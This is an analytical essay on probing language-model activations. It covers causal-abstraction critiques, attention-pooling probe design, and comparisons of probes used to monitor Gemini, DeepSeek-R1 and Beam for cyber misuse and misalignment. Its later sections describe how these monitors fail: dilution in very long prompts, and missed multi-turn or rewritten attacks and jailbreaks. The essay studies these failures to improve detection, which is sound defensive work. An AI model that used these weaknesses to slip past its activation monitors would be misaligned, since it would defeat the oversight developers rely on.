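Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the old debate about how expressive a probe should be returns in a new form with causal methods, which their defenders often present as the way to resolve it. They criticize causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for explaining what networks compute. Under this framework, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables.

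In one of their tasks, a model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, have found a mango. The next sentence begins "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If a researcher replaces that variable's value with the value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm's answer switches to "Kristi".

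To make the same change in the network, the researcher applies an invertible function φ to the activation h. Some coordinates of φ(h) stand for the variable, and the researcher replaces them with the corresponding coordinates from the other sentence, applies φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Training adjusts φ to raise this score, usually with φ restricted to a rotation or another linear map.

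Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, the test is almost uninformative, because any network that solves a task implements, in this sense, any algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at each layer, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

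The proof uses φ much like a lookup table. Because every input has its own activation, φ can treat each input separately and write the algorithm's variables into chosen coordinates. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, which φ⁻¹ can map to any activation that makes the later layers produce the required answer. The algorithm runs inside φ, just as an MLP probe can compare two words that the network never compares.

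The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in their experiments a flexible φ aligned the name algorithm almost perfectly even with language models whose weights were still random. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own accuracy much more closely and came near 100% only at the end of training.

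Testing on sentences with names that had not appeared in training catches some of these false successes. The flexible maps scored poorly on such sentences, so they had not captured a general rule for the task. But linear maps can also mislead, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards linear maps, but that they can't formally justify this preference.

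### Using the reader's form to design an intervention

Matching gives one reason for choosing a particular restriction on an edit. A test of whether a particular head reads a property should change only what that head can read. A change to a token's normalised vector doesn't affect the token's key if the change is orthogonal to every row of the head's key matrix. If the matrix has 128 rows, a researcher studying why the head attends to that token can therefore limit the edit to those 128 directions. The key-swap test on Llama's heads restricted its edits in this way. The head's value matrix reads different directions, so a test of what the head moves needs a different restriction. The restriction is much weaker when the reader is the whole rest of the network, as in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, because many layers together can read almost anything.

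A matched probe can also rule out some explanations before any intervention. If a well-trained probe with the same form as an attention head can't extract agreement from a layer, no head there computes agreement by itself. A head may still contribute by copying the noun's number into the verb's vector, which lets a later MLP layer compute agreement.

When an edit has no effect, the type of component that reads the edited information helps to explain why. If the researcher removed only linear information and an MLP layer comes next, that layer may have read the remaining nonlinear information. If the reader is an attention head and the edit covered everything it can read, the researcher can conclude that the answer did not depend on that head's access to the property. Even then, other heads may have taken over, as they probably did in Claude 3.5 Haiku when one head stopped attending to "Sally",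 so the network could still rely on the property.

Matching a probe to an attention head doesn't remove the need to edit the head's input. To find out whether the head uses grammatical number, a researcher has to change that information in the vectors the trained head receives, check whether its attention or output changes, and then check whether the verb the model predicts changes too. The first check depends on the head's actual weights and the second on everything after the head, and a newly trained probe contains neither.

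## Whether the match matters when the aim is detection

A company that uses a probe to catch harmful requests needs one that misses few of them and raises few false alarms, including on kinds of text absent from the training data. It does not need to know what the network does with the information, so matching the probe's form to the network's own components is worthwhile only if it reduces those errors.

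Several developers rely on such probes, which take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a reviewing model and an investigative agent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that shaped the probes Google uses to detect cyberattack requests.

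A detector has to turn the activations of many tokens into one score. The simplest methods use only the last token or average all of them. An attention-pooling probe instead learns how much weight to give each token, and its name suggests that it reads activations the way a transformer does.

### How attention pooling works

With one head, the probe computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ) + b, where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

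Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and the probe learns the vectors q and v and the constant b. q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe reads from it. If q is zero, every token gets the same weight, so the probe averages over the tokens.

Suppose each activation is a single number measuring how suspicious the token is, with q = v = 1 and b = 0. The table compares three texts of three tokens each.

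| Text | Activations | Average | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0, 0, 4 | 1.33 | 3.86 |
| Harmless, on a sensitive topic | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Harmless | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros dilute the score of the one suspicious token, so the harmful text's average falls between those of the two harmless texts. No single threshold on the average can separate it from both. Attention pooling gives the suspicious token 96% of the weight, so a threshold of 2 separates the harmful text from the harmless ones.

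The probe's q is the same for every text, whereas an attention head computes its query from the current token's activation, so the query changes with the text. EleutherAI, a research organisation, explains in *Attention Probes* (2025) that each head of such a probe gives every token one score instead of scoring every pair of tokens. Its design therefore differs from that of the attentional probe that recovered syntax trees from BERT.

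A short calculation shows what the fixed query gives up. With b = 0, multiplying through by the sum of the exponentials shows that the score exceeds a threshold τ exactly when

Σₜ exp(q·hₜ)(v·hₜ − τ) > 0

Each term depends on one token. In the number-agreement example, if the noun's vector holds only x and the verb's only y, the condition has the form F(x) + G(y) > 0. No such sum is positive for exactly the pairs that agree, for the same reason that no linear rule works. Two heads can detect agreement if one gives more weight to plural words and the other to singular words, because the difference between their outputs is then zero only when both words have the same number. But this method only checks whether all the words match, so it fails on "the keys to the cabinet are".

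### Predicting DeepSeek-R1's answers

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used attention pooling in *Reasoning Theater* to study how early a model settles on an answer. DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, reasoned in writing about four-option multiple-choice questions. The probe received the activations of all tokens up to some point in the reasoning and predicted which option the model would eventually choose. The researchers trained one probe per layer and tested the probes on 528 new questions, averaging accuracy over all points in the reasoning.

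| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 87.98% |
| Linear | 31.85% |
| Attention pooling, trained on random labels | 28.24% |

Boppana and colleagues argue that the model does not keep its answer in every token's activation, so a probe has to find the tokens that hold it. That is plausible, but the linear probe read one token at a time, so the comparison changes both how many tokens the probe can read and whether it learns to weight them. A linear probe on the average of the same tokens would have separated the two effects.

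The linear probe also reused the training settings that the researchers had chosen for the attention probe. The attention probe's accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% across the settings they tried, so a linear probe with settings chosen for it might have done better. The 56-point gap is good evidence that reading across tokens helps, but it doesn't measure how much the learned weights contribute.

The random-label control is meant to show that the attention probe reads out the model's answer rather than working it out itself. It does rule out some errors, such as test questions leaking into the training data or scores being inflated by picking the best of many layers, because either should also have raised the control probe's score well above chance.

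But the control can't rule out that the probe works out the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. Random labels follow no rule that applies to new questions, so even a probe that could solve every question would score at chance after training on them. The score of 28.24% is therefore weak evidence about the probe's capacity, and subtracting it from 87.98% does not give selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense, which requires random labels that a probe can memorise.

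The results by layer are better evidence. Probes with the same design, questions and labels succeeded from about layer 20 of DeepSeek-R1 but not in earlier layers. If a probe could learn the answers from the text alone, it should have succeeded in the early layers too. Probing an untrained copy of the model would be a further check.

Without further training, the probes also predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 67.77% accuracy. On the original questions, ending the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95% preserved 97% of the model's performance and saved 68% of the tokens. Those savings are useful whether or not the probe resembles a component of DeepSeek-R1.

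### When simpler pooling does as well

EleutherAI's comparison was fairer to the simpler methods. It covered three layers in each of two small Gemma models and used two collections of datasets. The first included news topics, customer requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The second came from earlier research on what individual neurons represent.

On the first collection, averaging usually beat using the last token, and attention pooling with eight heads mostly beat averaging. With one head, its results were mixed. On the second collection, using the last token usually beat averaging, and attention pooling was not clearly better than using the last token. EleutherAI concluded that attention pooling is mostly comparable to whichever simple method suits the dataset.

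Attention pooling can reproduce both averaging and taking the last token. Setting q to zero gives the average, and EleutherAI's version also had a learned preference for position, which can put all the weight on the last token. When attention pooling does worse than either method, the cause must be training, not a lack of expressive power. Training also affected the simple probes. Averaging did better with an optimiser suited to small convex problems, and the eight-head probe won every comparison only when the averaging probes used the other optimiser.

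Learning which tokens matter is especially hard when one label is rare. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict a safety classifier's labels. With unbalanced data, attention pooling was consistently worse than a linear probe on the averaged activations, because rare examples provide little training signal for finding the relevant tokens. Balancing the labels helped substantially.

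Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a more extreme shortage, in which a developer monitoring for misbehaviour may have thousands of harmless examples but only a few of misbehaviour. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers with one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared.

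On the spam task, attention-pooling probes had a lower AUROC when negatives far outnumbered positives, but often caught a large share of the spam when trained on balanced data. The training method may partly explain this, since Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted examples to offset the imbalance for their linear probes but describe no such weighting for attention pooling. The advantage of extra negatives also did not clearly carry over to spam text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

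### Long prompts to Gemini

Google's experiments show how much a ranking of probes can change on new data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on 3,175 prompts, nearly all short, to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on other kinds of prompts, including ones that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and combined a harmful request with large amounts of ordinary code.

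The table gives error rates in percent. The last column combines all nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.13 | 0.5 | 70.48 | 6.18 |
| Attention pooling | 87.88 | 0.0 | 2.40 | 3.53 |
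| Maximum per head | 0.4 | 7.76 | 5.17 | 5.35 |
| Attention pooling in short windows, then maximum | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.41 | 2.64 |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts too | 1.34 | 1.17 | 3.33 | 2.38 |

Attention pooling was far better than averaging at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. But it missed most of the long attacks. At one point, Kramár and colleagues describe its problem on long prompts as too many false alarms, but the results show too many missed attacks.

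The three-token example shows why. If the suspicious token, with activation 4, appears among 999,999 zeros, its exponential of about 55 is tiny next to the sum of theirs, and the score falls from 3.86 to 0.0002. Raising q from 1 to 5 would bring the score up to 3.99, but training only on short texts does little to push q that high. Adding long prompts to the training data fixed the problem but took 22 times as much training compute.

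The solution that took less compute was to change how the probe combines tokens. Google's chosen probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Distant tokens then can't dilute the signal from a harmful request, and averaging within the window limits false alarms from single tokens. This change made the probe a better detector but less like an attention head, since attention heads do not take a maximum over windows.

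An automated search reached a similar design. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model and keeps the best ones, to improve an ordinary attention-pooling probe. It tried about 2,500 designs, aiming only to reduce their errors. The researchers selected two for further tests. Both relied on maxima, and the later one did about as well as Google's chosen probe.

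Even with the new architecture, the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise the attack. Only 41 of the training examples were multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation also requires training on diverse data.

When the training and test data came from the same source, plain attention pooling was among the best designs. On 12 public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, its median AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. But Google's version first passes each activation through a small MLP, so the gain may come from that extra capacity. The researchers' own linear probe reached only 0.814, so the gap between the two linear probes was about four times the gap between attention pooling and the better linear probe. The researchers attribute their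 linear probe's low score to training settings tuned for larger probes.

### A recurrent probe for a transformer

The most direct test of matching in a detector comes from the company Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained several probes on the activations of Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters. They divided long conversations into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled more than a million of them. Each probe had to flag harmful chunks as they appeared and stop flagging once the model refused or moved on to harmless work.

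Their preferred probe is recurrent. It carries a memory of 128 numbers through the conversation and updates it at every token with a minGRU, a simplified version of the gated recurrent unit:

mₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ mₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ cₜ

The gate zₜ and the new content cₜ depend only on the current token. A gate near 1 overwrites the memory and a gate near 0 preserves it, so the probe can keep or discard evidence. The probe never compares a query with a key.

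A competing design had full attention between tokens, in which each token forms its own query. It also used Beam's output gate and method of normalising queries and keys, but it had no information about position. The table gives AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates below 10% and rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1.

| Probe | Chunks | Whole conversations | Isolated requests |
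|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (minGRU) | 0.884 | 0.950 | 0.867 |
| Full attention | 0.871 | 0.951 | not reported |
| MLP on one token at a time | 0.835 | 0.939 | 0.866 |
| Attention pooling | 0.786 | 0.930 | 0.873 |

The probe that most resembled Beam's attention did no better than the recurrent one and needed substantially more computation. The recurrent probe's lead on chunks is small given the standard error of 0.006 on each score, and there is no meaningful difference on whole conversations. Mamba-2, another recurrent design, scored 0.878 on chunks. If matching helps, the advantage was too small to see here.

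Attention pooling did worse on chunks than a probe that looked at one token at a time, probably because its score stays high after the harmful part is over. In the example with q = v = 1, the score after the activations 0 and 4 is 3.93, and three more zeros lower it only to 3.73, so the probe would still raise an alarm. At the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations, attention pooling flagged 17% of harmless chunks, compared with 11% for the recurrent probe. On isolated requests, where no earlier text can keep the score high, it was slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

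The labels mattered more than the choice between these designs. When Alfano and colleagues trained a recurrent probe with one label per conversation instead of one per chunk, its score on harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, while its score on whole conversations rose from 0.947 to 0.958. The recurrent probe and the MLP performed similarly with 10,000 labelled chunks, and the recurrent probe became better at locating harmful chunks only when there were more training data.

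### Recordings of animals

The clearest pattern in favour of matching comes from audio rather than language. In *Multi-Layer Attentive Probing Improves Transfer of Audio Representations for Bioacoustics*, Miron, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared probes on networks that identify animals from their sounds. The linear probe averaged the activations over time, while the attention probe learned how much weight to give each moment. The attention probe did better on all the transformers, but it didn't improve results on EfficientNet, a convolutional network that treats a recording's spectrogram as an image.

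Miron and colleagues suggest that a transformer is best paired with an attention-based probe, and that EfficientNet did not benefit from one because it does not explicitly model how sounds depend on each other over time. A strength of their comparison is that it varies both the probe and the network.

Probe capacity is a serious alternative explanation. On the last layer of a transformer, the attention probe had 2.4 million weights and the linear probe about 38,000. Extra weights do not always help. The attention probe for EfficientNet had 105 million and gained nothing, although a probe that large may have been harder to train. The networks also differed in size and training data.

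Among the transformers, attention probes helped most with networks that had learned from unlabelled audio, and generally less after the same networks were trained further on labelled sounds. This further training doesn't change how a transformer reads its activations, so the architecture alone can't explain the size of the gain. The training may have made the relevant information easier to find in an average of the activations.

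### Two explanations for the benefit of pooling

There is a good argument that attention pooling works because transformers use attention. A transformer does not have to copy a fact into every later token, because an attention head can fetch it when needed. Information may therefore stay at the few tokens where the network computed it, and a probe that selects tokens can find it there. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes the related argument that pooling can recover information that no single position retains. The results from DeepSeek-R1 fit this account.

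Any classifier of long texts or recordings has to combine many parts, often only a few of which matter, whatever network produced the activations. The need to find a harmful sentence in a long prompt comes from the prompt rather than from how the network reads it. Kramár and colleagues note that taking the maximum over short windows was an established technique in text classification with convolutional networks before transformers existed.

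Probes that select tokens without imitating attention can help distinguish the two accounts, because they should do worse on transformers if resemblance to attention matters. On Beam, the recurrent probe did about as well as full attention. On Gemini, taking each head's maximum caught nearly all the long attacks that attention pooling missed, but it raised more false alarms on long prompts and had a higher combined error. The designs that companies use vary widely. According to Alfano and colleagues, one Anthropic system uses a linear probe with a moving average, while OpenAI combines attention pooling with a gradual decay of older tokens.

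A probe that is better at detecting a property may be worse at finding a direction that affects the network. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, a 2026 study of three models, attention-pooling probes recognised combinations of colour and shape more accurately than probes on averaged activations. But adding the averaging probes' directions to the activations steered the models better than adding the directions of attention-pooling probes trained without an extra constraint. If attention pooling were more accurate because it read the activations as the network does, one would expect its directions to steer the models better.

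A better test would compare attention pooling with averaging on a transformer and on a recurrent language model of similar size, trained on the same text. A recurrent model can't look back at earlier tokens, so its current state has to hold whatever it will need later. If attention pooling helped only with the transformer, that would support the idea that the match matters. If it helped equally with both, the structure of the texts would be the simpler explanation.
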